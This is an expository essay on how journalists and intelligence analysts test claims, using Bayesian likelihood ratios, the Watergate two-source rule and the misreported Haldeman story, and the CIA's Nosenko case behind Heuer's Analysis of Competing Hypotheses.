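# Independent Sources and Competing Hypotheses: How Journalists, Intelligence Analysts and Users of AI Test Claims

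## What makes sources independent and evidence diagnostic

Most of what people believe about events they did not witness rests on what others said, wrote or recorded. Journalists and intelligence analysts have developed methods for deciding how far to trust such material. Journalists look for people and documents whose accounts of an event do not derive from one another. Intelligence analysts, whose material is often fragmentary and sometimes planted, write down several explanations and ask which of them the evidence favours. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) traces the underlying problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. The problem takes a new form with language models, AI systems trained on text to produce text, which both make claims and weigh other people's.

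Both methods rest on a little probability theory, and one everyday example illustrates most of it. A reporter at a local paper hears that the town's swimming pool will close permanently.

### The terms

A *source* is a person, document, recording, instrument or AI system that someone gets a claim from. Here the first source is a lifeguard who says the pool will close. *Corroboration* is support from another source that adds its own evidence. A council budget with no money for the pool after March would corroborate the lifeguard's claim.

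Whether a second source does add anything depends largely on *provenance*, the chain by which a claim, image or document reached the person who uses it. If a reader sends the reporter a photograph of a closure notice, its provenance runs from whoever took the picture through everyone who forwarded it, and the notice may turn out to hang on a pool in another town. *Circular reporting* occurs when one original report comes back through several channels and somebody counts it several times. The lifeguard tells a parent, the parent posts the news in a neighbourhood group, a rival paper quotes the group, and the reporter now thinks she has three sources. (Intelligence services made the same mistake, at much greater cost, over Iraq's weapons programmes.)

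Sources are *independent* if their errors are unrelated. The philosopher Zach Barnett (2019) states the condition exactly in *Belief Dependence*. Whether we suppose the claim is true or suppose it is false, learning what one source said must not change the chance of what the other will say. The suppositions are needed because two reliable people will usually agree simply by both being right. Barnett points out that two students who each answer correctly five times in six must agree on at least two thirds of the questions, even if they have never met. Agreement is therefore not a sign that sources copied each other or that they are independent.

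A *hypothesis* is a possible answer that evidence can count for or against. The reporter has at least three: the pool will close for good, it will close for repairs, or it will stay open. Evidence is *diagnostic* if it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under the others. A council advertisement selling the pool's pumps would be diagnostic, but a council spokesman's refusal to comment would not be if he refuses to comment on everything.

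### What a second source is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before considering the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false (or if a specific rival hypothesis is true).

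Suppose that about one in ten rumours of this kind proves right, so the prior odds of closure are 1 to 9. The lifeguard has an 80% chance of saying that the pool is closing if it is, and a 20% chance if it is not. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. The reporter then asks the cashier, who is equally reliable and also says that the pool is closing.

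How far the odds should move now depends on the ratio for the two statements together. That joint ratio is the lifeguard's ratio of 4 multiplied by a ratio for the cashier, and the cashier's ratio must take into account that the lifeguard has already spoken:

P(cashier asserts it, given that the lifeguard did and it is true) ÷ P(cashier asserts it, given that the lifeguard did and it is false)

| How the cashier came to her view | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Her ratio | Joint ratio | Probability of closure |
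|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 80% | 20% | 4 | 16 | 64% |
| Copies the lifeguard half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 | 40% |
| Always repeats the lifeguard | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 | 31% |

In the middle row, the cashier copies the lifeguard half the time and otherwise forms her own view, which is right 80% of the time. If the lifeguard correctly says the pool is closing, she agrees with him 90% of the time, with 50 points coming from copying and 40 from her own judgment. If he is wrong, she still agrees 60% of the time, with 50 points from copying and 10 from her own mistakes. Although she forms half of her statements herself, the likelihood ratio of her agreement falls from 4 (80/20) to 1.5 (90/60). It falls this far because copying raises her chance of repeating a true report only from 80% to 90%, but raises her chance of repeating a false one from 20% to 60%.

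The same two statements can thus warrant quite different conclusions. Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that, when experts state degrees of belief, what a listener should conclude from two opinions depends on what the listener already thought about how the experts are related. Independence also doesn't make sources reliable. Wright (2024) stresses in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that statistical independence alone has no bearing on whether either of two judgments is right. Two people who answer by tossing coins are independent, but each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their agreement is no evidence that their answer is correct.

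### Three ways in which independence fails

Copying is the most familiar way for sources to lose their independence, and it can be hard to recognise because copies are often imperfect. Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who rolls a die before each logic problem. If he rolls a six, he writes the opposite of his neighbour Beth's answer; otherwise he copies her. Chad's answers differ from Beth's on about one problem in six, and he is right more often than not, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Small discrepancies between two accounts are therefore weak evidence that they are independent. Barnett also describes a student who polls three friends and adopts the majority view. Her answer doesn't depend completely on any one friend, but it adds nothing for someone who has heard all three, much as a press round-up adds nothing for a reader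 who has seen the articles in it.

Sources may also share an informant. Suppose the lifeguard and the cashier have never discussed the closure, but both heard of it from the pool's manager, who has the same 80% and 20% rates and is their only basis for the claim. Then the combined ratio of their reports cannot exceed the manager's ratio of 4. If each of them passes on his view correctly 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, one report has a ratio of about 2.8 and two have a ratio of about 3.8. The second report is useful because it makes it more likely that the manager did say the pool was closed. But even twenty staff members who relied on him could not raise the probability above 31%, so to go higher the reporter needs a source who did not get the claim from the manager.

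A shared motive or assumption is harder to detect, because it can link people who have had no contact. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a pay dispute leads all the staff to talk of closure whatever the truth. Otherwise they judge separately, and each person's overall rates remain 80% and 20%. The joint ratio for two of them falls from 16 to 5.8 and the probability of closure from 64% to 39%, about the same reduction as copying half the time would cause. The ratio falls further as more staff agree. If ten of them all say that the pool is closing, it is only about 1.7, because ten fallible people who judge for themselves would seldom be unanimous, and the pay dispute becomes the better explanation of their agreement.

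Sources can share a common factor without being dishonest. In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people determine the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They may each have discovered it alone. Once one of them has judged the bird to be male, the others must reach the same verdict, so an onlooker should be 90% confident whether he has heard from one of them or all of them. Barnett also gives a milder example, in which students tend to get the same problems wrong because their teacher explains some topics well and others badly. Phone records and seating plans can expose copying but not every common factor, so a reporter also has to ask what her sources were looking at and what they took for granted.

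### Do followers add anything?

Goldman's paper contains the best-known argument that the number of people who hold a view is not by itself evidence for it. Goldman considers a layperson who faces two experts who disagree and notices that one has many more supporters. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour that a hearer gets from a second, third and fourth person, all of whom accepted it uncritically. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, since people with identical opinions are right equally often, but Goldman shows that this does not entitle each follower's opinion to the same weight as the guru's.

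His proof generalizes the calculation in the table's last row. Let X be the first expert, Y the second and H the hypothesis. The joint ratio for their agreement is X's own ratio multiplied by P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false). For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the fraction equals 1 and Y adds no support. The same holds if Y adopts X's view only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true beliefs as for false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For Y to add support, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

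In Goldman's account, Y can meet that condition either by bypassing X, as a second eyewitness does, or by starting from X's reasons but examining them and being prepared to reject them. By that account, a follower who would have caught some of the errors does add evidence. Barnett gives the example of a copyist who has a 50% chance of finding a mistake when there is one. If the cashier starts from the lifeguard's story but has the same chance of catching an error, and never rejects the story when it is true, her ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The joint ratio is then 8 and the probability of closure is 47%. She is a better second source than the cashier who did her own work half the time and copied blindly the rest, even though she never looked for the news herself.

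David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies to Goldman that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general and that the formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, set out his counter-example. Someone hears a meteorologist forecast cold weather, then learns that several apparently sensible people believe the forecast because they know his record. These people could not forecast the weather themselves, but they may be good judges of forecasters, so their trust is a reason to trust him. Andrew Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. He argues that even if most climate scientists took their view from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues to believe.

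Jennifer Lackey reaches a similar result in a 2013 chapter that Barnett discusses at length, by considering two kinds of follower. The agreement of a follower who used some judgment in relying on the first source carries some weight. If the follower merely parroted the source, the belief was irrational and would have carried little weight anyway. Lackey concludes that people who are equally competent and well informed need no special rule about dependence.

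The chicken example counts against this last step. Those millions of people are rational, equally skilled and in no sense parrots, yet together they count as one source. Barnett also answers Lackey on followers who vet a source before relying on it. In his example, Chad decides that Beth is good at logic, then copies her exam answer without checking it. If nobody knew how Chad rated Beth, his agreement suggests that he rated her well, which is new evidence. Once his favourable rating is known, the copied answer adds nothing, since the rating would be worth just as much if he had missed the exam. The same distinction can apply to Coady's forecaster. The followers' trust in his record is a reason to believe him, but once that trust is known, their agreement about tomorrow's weather adds nothing.

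This seems right, and it does not refute Goldman's formula. Coady and Lackey undermine the quick inference from "she got it from him" to "she can be ignored". A reporter can usefully ask whether the second source would have said something else if the first had been wrong.

Coady also applies his argument to rumours. People dislike looking gullible, so they tend to pass on only what they find plausible, and a rumour that has travelled far has seemed plausible to many of them. Alexandra objects that what a group finds plausible depends on what it already believes, which is why the blood libel against Jews spread widely in medieval Europe. He does accept that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so as they circulate, because the listeners have a stake in the truth, several colleagues usually know something relevant, and everybody knows who is unreliable. Talk among the pool's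 staff might meet those conditions, but talk in a neighbourhood group of several thousand people probably does not.

### Varied evidence, and an exception

If sources may share errors, collecting different kinds of evidence should help. In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the claim that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence. Wright connects it with the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who held that a theory becomes more credible when different classes of facts support it. Wright observes that ten identical experts who decide separately come close to checking the same evidence ten times. A budget, a lifeguard and a cancelled contract with the chlorine supplier are better evidence than three lifeguards, because it is hard to think of one mistake that would produce all three kinds.

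The thesis has exceptions. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that a second result from the same instrument can confirm more than a result from a new one. Suppose a kit for detecting pool leaks has a 20% chance of working perfectly and is otherwise a dud that shows a leak at random in one test out of five. Two positive results from separate kits have a joint likelihood ratio of about 5.1, while two from the same kit have a ratio of 7.25. A dud would rarely come up positive twice running, so a second positive from the same kit raises confidence in the kit as well as in the leak. Using two separate kits doesn't provide this repeat check on either one. The exception requires an instrument of doubtful quality whose errors vary from test to test. It doesn't apply to a reporter who asks the same lifeguard twice, because a lifeguard who is mistaken on Monday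 will normally make the same mistake on Tuesday.

Barnett describes a different exception, in which dependence is an advantage. Two people with complementary strengths, who rarely get the same question wrong, are less likely to share an error than two independent people, so their agreement is stronger evidence. A reporter who asks an accountant and an engineer about the pool may have this advantage.

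### Evidence that fits every hypothesis

The blind follower has a ratio of 1 because he would have said the same thing whether the claim was true or false. Any fact can have this defect. Suppose the reporter starts by assigning probabilities of 10% to permanent closure, 30% to repairs and 60% to business as usual. She then learns that the council has declined to comment, which it would do 70% of the time under each hypothesis. The rule multiplies every probability by 0.7, and rescaling them to add up to 100% returns them to 10%, 30% and 60%. The refusal fits the closure story well, but it supports none of the hypotheses because it fits them all equally well.

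This is easy to miss when looking at only one explanation. A reporter who suspects a closure and asks whether each fact fits will keep answering yes, and will feel that her case is getting stronger. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, or to give it too much weight. The remedy is to ask how probable the same fact would be if a rival explanation were true. The CIA's Richards Heuer built his Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a procedure for comparing explanations in a matrix, on this idea.

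How diagnostic a piece of evidence is depends on which rival hypothesis it is tested against. Next the reporter finds that the council has drained the pool, which it would do 90% of the time before a permanent closure, 90% of the time before repairs and 10% of the time otherwise. Draining is about 2.5 times as likely if the pool is closing permanently as if it is not, so the probability of closure rises from 10% to 21%. But draining is equally likely before closure and before repairs, so repairs remain three times as likely as closure, however many photographs of the empty pool she collects.

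Then she sees the advertisement for the pumps. If the council was closing the pool permanently, there was perhaps a 40% chance that it would advertise them, compared with about 1% under either of the other hypotheses. If the draining and the advertisement are independent given each hypothesis, the advertisement raises the probability of permanent closure from 21% to 92%. Under permanent closure, the draining was more probable than the advertisement (90% against 40%), but the advertisement was 40 times as probable under permanent closure as under repairs.

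## Watergate and the two-source rule, 1972

The best-known attempt to make independent sources a newsroom rule comes from the Washington Post's coverage of Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. On 17 June 1972 police caught five men with bugging equipment in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. Two Post reporters, Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, traced the burglars' money to Nixon's re-election committee and then followed the trail into the White House. Their rule was that an allegation needed two sources. On 25 October 1972 the Post published a partly false allegation for which the reporters thought they had four sources.

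### The rule and its purpose

Bernstein explained the rule in a talk, MPR's *Carl Bernstein at University of Minnesota* (1973). He and Woodward had decided very early to put nothing in the paper unless they could confirm it with two sources. Both sources had to be in a position to know, and very often they had different objectives. A tip from an unknown caller did not count as one of the two, so the reporters had to confirm it in two other places. Checkology's *Watergate and “Woodstein”*, a news literacy lesson, describes the "unwritten rule" more narrowly, as applying to information about possible criminal wrongdoing.

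The reporters needed such a rule because, as Bernstein told his audience, their stories rested almost wholly on anonymous sources. Guards at the re-election committee escorted visitors in and out, so the two men visited its employees at home in the evenings. James M. Perry, in *Watergate Case Study*, describes one who told them in tears that her colleagues were shredding documents. People like her feared for their jobs. Readers can't judge what an unnamed source is likely to know and want, so they have to rely on the newspaper's word. Esther Enkin wrote as executive editor of CBC News that because Woodward and Bernstein could not name their most secret source, they had to corroborate what he told them and would have taken the blame if he was wrong. Bernstein also credited the rule with keeping many White House leaks out of the paper.

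Some of the Post's strongest stories hardly depended on the two-source rule. On 1 August 1972 the paper reported that a $25,000 cheque, apparently meant for Nixon's campaign, had ended up in a burglar's bank account. Bernstein had seen the cheque in Miami, and the fund-raiser whose name was on it told Woodward, on the record, that he had handed it to the campaign's finance officials. In mid-October the Post named a White House aide as the contact of Donald Segretti, who had organized dirty tricks against Democratic candidates. The White House called the report fundamentally inaccurate. The next day, Bernstein recalled, the New York Times published evidence of about twenty telephone calls from Segretti to the aide, the White House and one of the men behind the burglary. A telephone company's records and a reporter's confidential informants are unlikely to share a mistake. No document of this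 kind supported the story that went wrong ten days later.

The reporters themselves were the first to enforce the rule. They worked under city editor Barry Sussman, metropolitan editor Harry Rosenfeld, managing editor Howard Simons and executive editor Ben Bradlee, who made the final decision on the most serious stories. According to MPR's recording, Bernstein and Woodward told their editors "in general terms" who some of the sources were. That is enough to count sources, but an editor who knows only that two people work at the FBI can't easily find out whether both read the same report.

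### Four confirmations

On 29 September the Post had reported that John Mitchell, while serving as Attorney General, controlled a secret fund for gathering information about the Democrats, and that four other people could approve payments from it. An earlier Post story, which The Pulitzer Prizes reproduce, put the fund at more than $300,000. The reporters came to believe that the last of the four still unnamed was H. R. (Bob) Haldeman, the White House chief of staff. The article they wrote on 24 October claimed both that Haldeman had controlled the fund and that Hugh Sloan, the campaign's former treasurer, had told the grand jury so. The grand jury was a panel of citizens hearing evidence in secret to decide on criminal charges.

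Sloan was the most important of the four sources and the only one certain to know what he had told the grand jury. He had resigned, apparently because he disapproved of what was going on at the committee, but he was reluctant to inform on his old colleagues and spoke to the reporters in what Sussman called an "elliptical" way. He seemed to think that Haldeman controlled the fund, and the reporters assumed he had told the grand jury so, but nobody there had asked him about Haldeman. Woodward and Bernstein admit in *The hazards of journalism*, an excerpt from their 1974 book *All the President's Men*, that they had not asked Sloan what questions the grand jury put to him or how he replied.

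The next confirmation came from an FBI agent. With Woodward listening on another line, Bernstein asked the agent whether he was sure it was Haldeman. "Yeah," he said, "John Haldeman." When Bernstein called back to point out that Haldeman's first name was Bob, the agent replied that it was Haldeman and that he could never remember first names. Perry counts the slip among the warning signs the reporters overlooked. Nixon's other senior aide was John Ehrlichman, so the agent may have confused the two men or agreed to a name Bernstein had supplied. The reporters later called Bernstein's questioning perfunctory.

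Woodward then turned to the secret source whom Simons had nicknamed "Deep Throat", after a pornographic film of the time. Woodward relied on a code for confirmation when he should have insisted on a clear statement. A source who gives a coded yes is agreeing with something, but it may not be the sentence the reporter is about to print.

Bradlee questioned the two men that evening like a prosecutor, interrupting their summary of what the agent had said to demand the exact question and the exact reply. He did the same for what Deep Throat and Sloan had said. Sussman remembered this as new to the Post's Watergate meetings, and lawyers also read the copy for the first time. Bradlee later said he had suspected the reporters of targeting Haldeman too early, but that he himself was sure none of it could have happened without Haldeman. Everyone in the room wanted the story to be right, according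 to Perry, and Bradlee let it go ahead.

Simons was still uneasy and said he would feel more comfortable with a fourth source. With less than twenty minutes to the deadline, Bernstein telephoned a lawyer in the Justice Department and asked whether Haldeman was the missing name. The lawyer would not say. Bernstein told him that the Post already had the story from three sources and knew that Sloan had told the grand jury, and asked only for a warning if there was a reason to wait. The lawyer said he would like to help but couldn't say anything. Bernstein proposed to count to ten. The lawyer should hang up before he finished if there was a reason to hold the story, and staying on the line would mean the story was sound. The lawyer was still on the line when Bernstein reached ten, so Bernstein thanked him and reported a fourth confirmation.

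The lawyer had meant to warn the reporters off the story, but they counted him as a source who confirmed it. According to their book, he got the instructions backwards. When he met Sussman a year later, he said Bernstein had mixed up the signals.

Even without the mix-up, the silence would have been weak evidence. The lawyer had just said that he could not say anything, and a man who wants to keep out of a matter may well stay on the line until the caller has finished. Suppose there was an even chance that he was staying on for this reason, and otherwise a 10% chance that he would confuse the two signals. He would stay on the line 95% of the time if the story was right and 55% of the time if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Sussman says he told Bernstein it was "madness" to confirm a story of this kind through silence, but he did not get the story stopped.

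The White House gave the reporters one more chance to catch the error. Woodward read the story to Gerald Warren, the deputy press secretary, who called back an hour later to say that the reference to Haldeman was untrue. The reporters thought the denial sounded half-hearted and added it to the article. They had some reason to discount it, because for months officials had attacked accurate stories with statements that sounded like denials but contradicted nothing, which reporters called "non-denial denials". By October, reporters could expect an angry response from the White House whether a story was true or false, so it had little value as evidence.

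### The false part and the true part

The next morning, with Sloan present, his lawyer flatly denied to a CBS reporter that Sloan had told the grand jury that Haldeman controlled the fund. The lawyer later told Woodward that Sloan had not said it to the FBI or any other federal investigator either. Woodward had promised not to reveal that Sloan was one of his sources, so he asked whether Haldeman had in fact controlled the fund. The lawyer would not comment, but said he wouldn't recommend an apology to Haldeman. That night Sloan told Bernstein that the denial was "strictly limited to your story". The reporters understood him to mean that Haldeman had controlled the money but that the subject had never come up before the grand jury.

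Sussman later counted two more mistakes. The article said that the FBI had interviewed Haldeman, which it had not, and it gave his age as 47 when he was 46. Bradlee said in an interview with the Academy of Achievement that everything had depended on whether the witness had told the grand jury.

The White House used the narrow error to deny the broad claim. Nixon's press secretary, Ron Ziegler, called the story "shabby journalism". According to Western Kentucky University's *Uncaptioned cartoon about Nixon campaign slush fund*, he also denied that a secret fund existed and that Haldeman had any connection with one. In his diary for that day, Haldeman called this "a good strong denial" and expected it to serve as the main answer (*H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, 1972).

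Later evidence supported the claim about Haldeman. Deep Throat told Woodward afterwards, this time plainly, that the essential facts were right and that Haldeman "ran the money". The New Republic's *Questions the Ervin Committee Should Ask* reported that Haldeman had $350,000 in cash sent to the White House in April 1972. This shows that he could command large sums of political money, but not that he approved payments to spies. Haldeman resigned on 30 April 1973, and Ziegler apologized to the Post the next day. In March 1974 a grand jury charged Haldeman and six other former aides with conspiracy to obstruct justice, but the charge concerned the cover-up and bears only indirectly on who controlled the fund. Perry concludes that the Post had the main point right and the details wrong.

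The reporters' questions had tested only the claim that Haldeman controlled the fund. An FBI agent who believed that claim would have said yes to "Are you sure it's Haldeman?" whether or not Sloan had told the grand jury about it. His answer could therefore support the claim about the fund while having a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim about the testimony. The editors counted confirmations for the story as a whole, so they treated evidence about the fund as if it also confirmed the testimony.

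The need to protect anonymous sources probably contributed to the false sentence. Perry says that the reporters struggled to make the story sound authoritative without exposing their sources. Citing grand jury testimony would have solved this problem by replacing an unnamed informant with a named official who had spoken under oath. Time's *Woodstein Meets Deep Throat* reports that the reporters, confused and angry after the error, exposed another source, the FBI agent, to his superior.

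### Was Deep Throat a second source?

The sharpest criticism of the rule came from Clark Mollenhoff, an investigative reporter who had covered Watergate for the Des Moines Register and had once worked for Nixon. His Nieman Reports article, *The Fiction of Janet Cooke and the Pulitzer Prize Surprise* (1981), concerns a later scandal at the Post. Janet Cooke had invented an eight-year-old heroin addict called Jimmy, and her story won a Pulitzer Prize before the paper discovered the fraud. She made the story seem authoritative by quoting officials on the city's drug problem, but none of them mentioned the boy, and they would have said the same things whether or not he existed. Mollenhoff thought that editors had learned to accept this kind of support from Watergate, especially from the belief that Deep Throat had been a sound second source.

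As Mollenhoff understood the arrangement, Deep Throat volunteered little. He listened to what Woodward already had and indicated whether it was right or wrong, "hot" or "cold". Mollenhoff wrote that the police rarely tell an informant what they know, and instead make him describe events in physical detail that they can check against other evidence. He added that the Post could have had a third, fourth or fifth source by repeating its story to people until enough of them said it was about right.

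A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose a reporter asks ten people about a story they know nothing about. If each has an even chance of saying that it sounds right, perhaps to please her or to seem well informed, she will get at least two confirmations about 99% of the time, whether the story is true or false. A rule that counts confirmations but ignores how many people she asked would therefore allow almost any story to be published.

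In Goldman's terms, however, a prompted answer still has value if the second person would be more likely to agree with a true story than with a false one. Someone who had read the investigators' files could listen to a reporter's account and reject the parts that were wrong. On 24 October Deep Throat did not reject the claim about Sloan's testimony, either because he didn't know what Sloan had said or because the code gave him no way to confirm one half of a story and reject the other. If Woodward had asked him to say in his own words what Sloan had testified, either problem would have been exposed.

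Mollenhoff also thought it sensible to doubt that Deep Throat existed until somebody named him. The Ransom Center (2011), which has exhibited Woodward's notes of a meeting with Deep Throat in a parking garage, records that he was Mark Felt, the FBI's Associate Director, whose identity became public in 2005. Mollenhoff could not have asked whether Felt's job made him less independent of the Post's other sources. Two of the four confirmations came from the FBI and another from the Justice Department, to which the FBI belongs. Feldstein (2004) cites the historian Stanley Kutler, who found that the Post's local reporting closely followed the FBI's work and relied mainly on the bureau's raw reports. If the agent and Felt had read the same report about Haldeman, their joint evidence could be no better than that report.

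Kutler's finding can't apply to everything the Post published. Woodward and Bernstein's telephone lists held several hundred names between them, with fewer than fifty on both, and many of the committee employees they visited had never spoken to a federal investigator. If Sloan's lawyer was right that Sloan had never named Haldeman to the FBI, the Bureau's belief that Haldeman controlled the fund did not come from Sloan. The Post may therefore have had two independent lines of evidence for that claim, one from Sloan, the campaign's treasurer, and one from the investigators, as the rule required. It had no good evidence for the claim about the testimony, because the one man who could have settled it had not been asked.

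This supports Mollenhoff's best-known point, that one direct witness with a good record and no ulterior motive is better than two to five people who repeat what they heard. A single precise question to Sloan would have been more useful than the other three confirmations together. The point does not always hold, however. If a direct witness asserts a claim 95% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 19. Five people who all repeat one informant with a ratio of 4 fall well short of that. But if three people each faithfully repeat a different informant, and the informants are independent with a ratio of 4 each, the joint ratio is 64. Hearsay is weak mainly because the people repeating a claim so often heard it from the same person.

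Mollenhoff concluded that any two-source or three-source rule is "nonsense" without a standard for weighing each source's credibility. He used confidential informants only to lead him to public records, other documents and witnesses whom the paper could quote, so that every paragraph could be supported without the informant. He admitted that this was not always possible. The Post's story about the cheque comes close to meeting his standard, but the Haldeman story does not.

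### Independent of whom?

Journalists also call a source "independent" when it has no interest of its own in the story, a sense that is easy to confuse with the one used here. At a conference reported in Nieman Reports' *How Journalists Use Sources*, someone asked whether any source is independent. Murrey Marder said no, because every source wants something, and a reporter should begin by asking what. Lars-Erik Nelson preferred to speak of relative independence, since on a story about arms control, an academic with no financial stake is more independent than an arms manufacturer.

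This is independence from an interest in the story. Two sources can each have such an interest and still be independent of each other. A disgruntled aide and a loyal one are biased in opposite directions, so their agreement is hard to attribute to bias. Bernstein's preference for people with different objectives therefore guards against a shared motive, such as the pay dispute at the pool.

Roy Gutman, who reported on Serbian atrocities in Bosnia, described how he kept witnesses' accounts separate. He spoke to one victim alone for as long as it took to get the whole story, then checked it with others independently, and he avoided anyone whom another reporter had already interviewed. This kept reporters from passing claims between witnesses, a risk that journalists tend to overlook. Bernstein carried a claim from one source to the next when he told the Justice Department lawyer what three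 other people had said.

Newspapers that report the same claim may not have independent sources for it. Byron Acohido, who covered the crash of TWA Flight 800 for the Seattle Times, told the same conference that two agencies with competing agendas had fed the press, usually anonymously. He surmised that the FBI supplied the New York Times while the National Transportation Safety Board worked with the Washington Post. For months, he said, every story was about a bomb, a theory that turned out to be wrong. A reader who saw it in several papers could not tell how many investigators, if any, had reached it independently.

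### The rule after Watergate

Bradlee once banned unnamed sources at the Post, but the ban lasted two days, according to the American Journalism Review. Reporters felt constrained, while the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal published important stories that the Post did not have. The review explained that whistleblowers may lose their jobs or worse if they speak on the record, so a paper that refuses them anonymity loses their information.

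The two-source rule has survived as a loosely defined convention. Enkin found that the codes of several major news organizations were not precise about it, and she gives two reasons. The first is that competition to publish quickly is fierce, and two sources may now be two blogs that assert the same thing. The second is that the decision also requires judgment about how valuable the information is, how good the source might be and what other corroboration exists, which a fixed number of sources cannot express. She advises always using two sources, preferably with the second on the record. If an editor has to rely on one, she thinks it is much better to name that person. She accepts that news can be valuable enough to stretch the rule, but cites the New York Times before the Iraq war as an example of the trouble that can follow.

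Enkin also asks reporters to describe an unnamed source as closely as they safely can, since "in the Department of National Defence" is much more informative than "government sources". Woodward and Bernstein did this too, with phrases such as "FBI sources". Such labels help readers judge what a source was in a position to know, and may also let them notice when two sources in a story work for the same organization.

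## The Nosenko case and the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Yuriy Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and intelligence service, was a CIA source in the 1960s. Some officers thought he was a Soviet plant and came to believe that anyone who supported his story was a plant as well, which left hardly anyone who could vouch for him. The argument about him lasted more than ten years and damaged the careers of several innocent CIA officers. It led Richards Heuer, who followed it from inside the agency, to ask how capable people could study the same man and reach opposite conclusions. The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) grew partly out of that question.

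### The defector

Heuer (1987) bases his account of the case, *Nosenko*, on the CIA's files and his own memory. In June 1962 Nosenko, the son of a former Soviet minister, was in Geneva as security officer to a delegation at disarmament talks. He offered the CIA information but did not want to defect. Tennent Bagley, one of the two CIA officers who met him, cabled headquarters that Nosenko had "conclusively proved his bona fides", meaning that he was what he claimed to be. John Hart, who later reviewed the case for the CIA, quoted the cable in his testimony to the House Select Committee on Assassinations (*Testimony of John Hart*, 1978).

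The agency soon changed its mind. Six months earlier another KGB officer, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had defected and reported that the KGB had an agent high in American intelligence. He predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Nosenko gave information on about ten of the operations that Golitsyn had described, although the two men had worked in different parts of the KGB. He also explained how the KGB had caught Pyotr Popov, a CIA agent in Soviet military intelligence, by tracking letters that an American diplomat had posted in Moscow. If this was true, the CIA could explain Popov's arrest without assuming that it had a traitor. Officers who already believed in a traitor concluded that the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect him.

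In January 1964 Nosenko returned to Geneva and said he wanted to defect at once. He also said he had twice been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union and had assassinated President Kennedy two months before. According to Nosenko, the KGB had never even questioned Oswald, a former Marine radar operator. The House Select Committee on Assassinations' *Oswald in the Soviet Union* records that he later told investigators that a private or corporal who had worked with radar would have been of no great interest.

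The CIA brought Nosenko to the United States, confined him in April 1964 and began a hostile interrogation. It held him without trial for more than three years, part of the time in a specially built unit, but he admitted only to some self-serving lies. In February 1967 Bagley, by then deputy chief of the Soviet Bloc Division, submitted an 835-page case that Nosenko was a plant. Colleagues called it the "Thousand Pager". Richard Helms, the CIA's director, then gave the case to the Office of Security. One of its officers, Bruce Solie, questioned Nosenko again in a friendly way for nine months and concluded that he was genuine. Helms accepted this, and in 1969 the CIA hired Nosenko as a consultant. Helms gave Solie a medal for his work on the case, as he had earlier given Bagley one for concluding that Nosenko was a plant.

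The CIA's Inspector General reported in 1968 that the Soviet Bloc Division had a reputation for a one-sided approach to counterintelligence. Ten years later, Hart told the House Select Committee on Assassinations that the agency had "failed miserably in its handling of the entire case".

### Five tests of truth

Heuer examined the reasoning in the CIA's six major studies of Nosenko, because Nosenko's bad treatment did not show that he was innocent. Heuer found five approaches to detecting deception, each with a different test of truth.

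The motive approach asks whether the adversary had a motive, an opportunity and the means to deceive. By this test, the CIA had good grounds for suspicion in the early 1960s. Kim Philby had once run British counterintelligence against the Soviet Union while working for the KGB, and Heinz Felfe had held the equivalent post in West Germany, where the KGB fed him double agents to advance his career. If the KGB had a similar agent in the CIA, it had a reason to send Nosenko, and that agent would have told it about Nosenko's meetings in Geneva. Officers who reasoned this way concluded that Nosenko was a plant. But motive, opportunity and means show only what could have happened. Heuer notes that most people have all three for cheating on their taxes, yet don't do it. Felfe's case was also a weak precedent, because the double agents who helped him had few secrets to give away, whereas Nosenko was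 a member of the KGB's own staff.

Bagley's report, the Thousand Pager, relied mainly on anomalies and inconsistencies, on the assumption that a genuine source tells a coherent story that agrees with what is already known. Nosenko gave three different dates for joining the KGB and lied about his rank. He claimed that in 1960 and 1961 he had been deputy chief of the section that worked against the American embassy in Moscow, but he knew nothing of some operations that the CIA had already discovered. The report concluded that he had probably never been in the KGB, although Golitsyn, whom its authors trusted, had known of him as a KGB officer.

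Officers who applied the same test with a different attitude reached the opposite conclusion. In 1968 the division's new leaders asked three experienced officers to re-examine the case. If any of them called an anomaly important, the other two had to address it. The three easily agreed that most of the anomalies on Bagley's list were insignificant, which left fourteen. They then voted two to one that Nosenko was genuine. One of the two in the majority had initially believed that Nosenko was a plant, and the dissenter became much less sure of his view.

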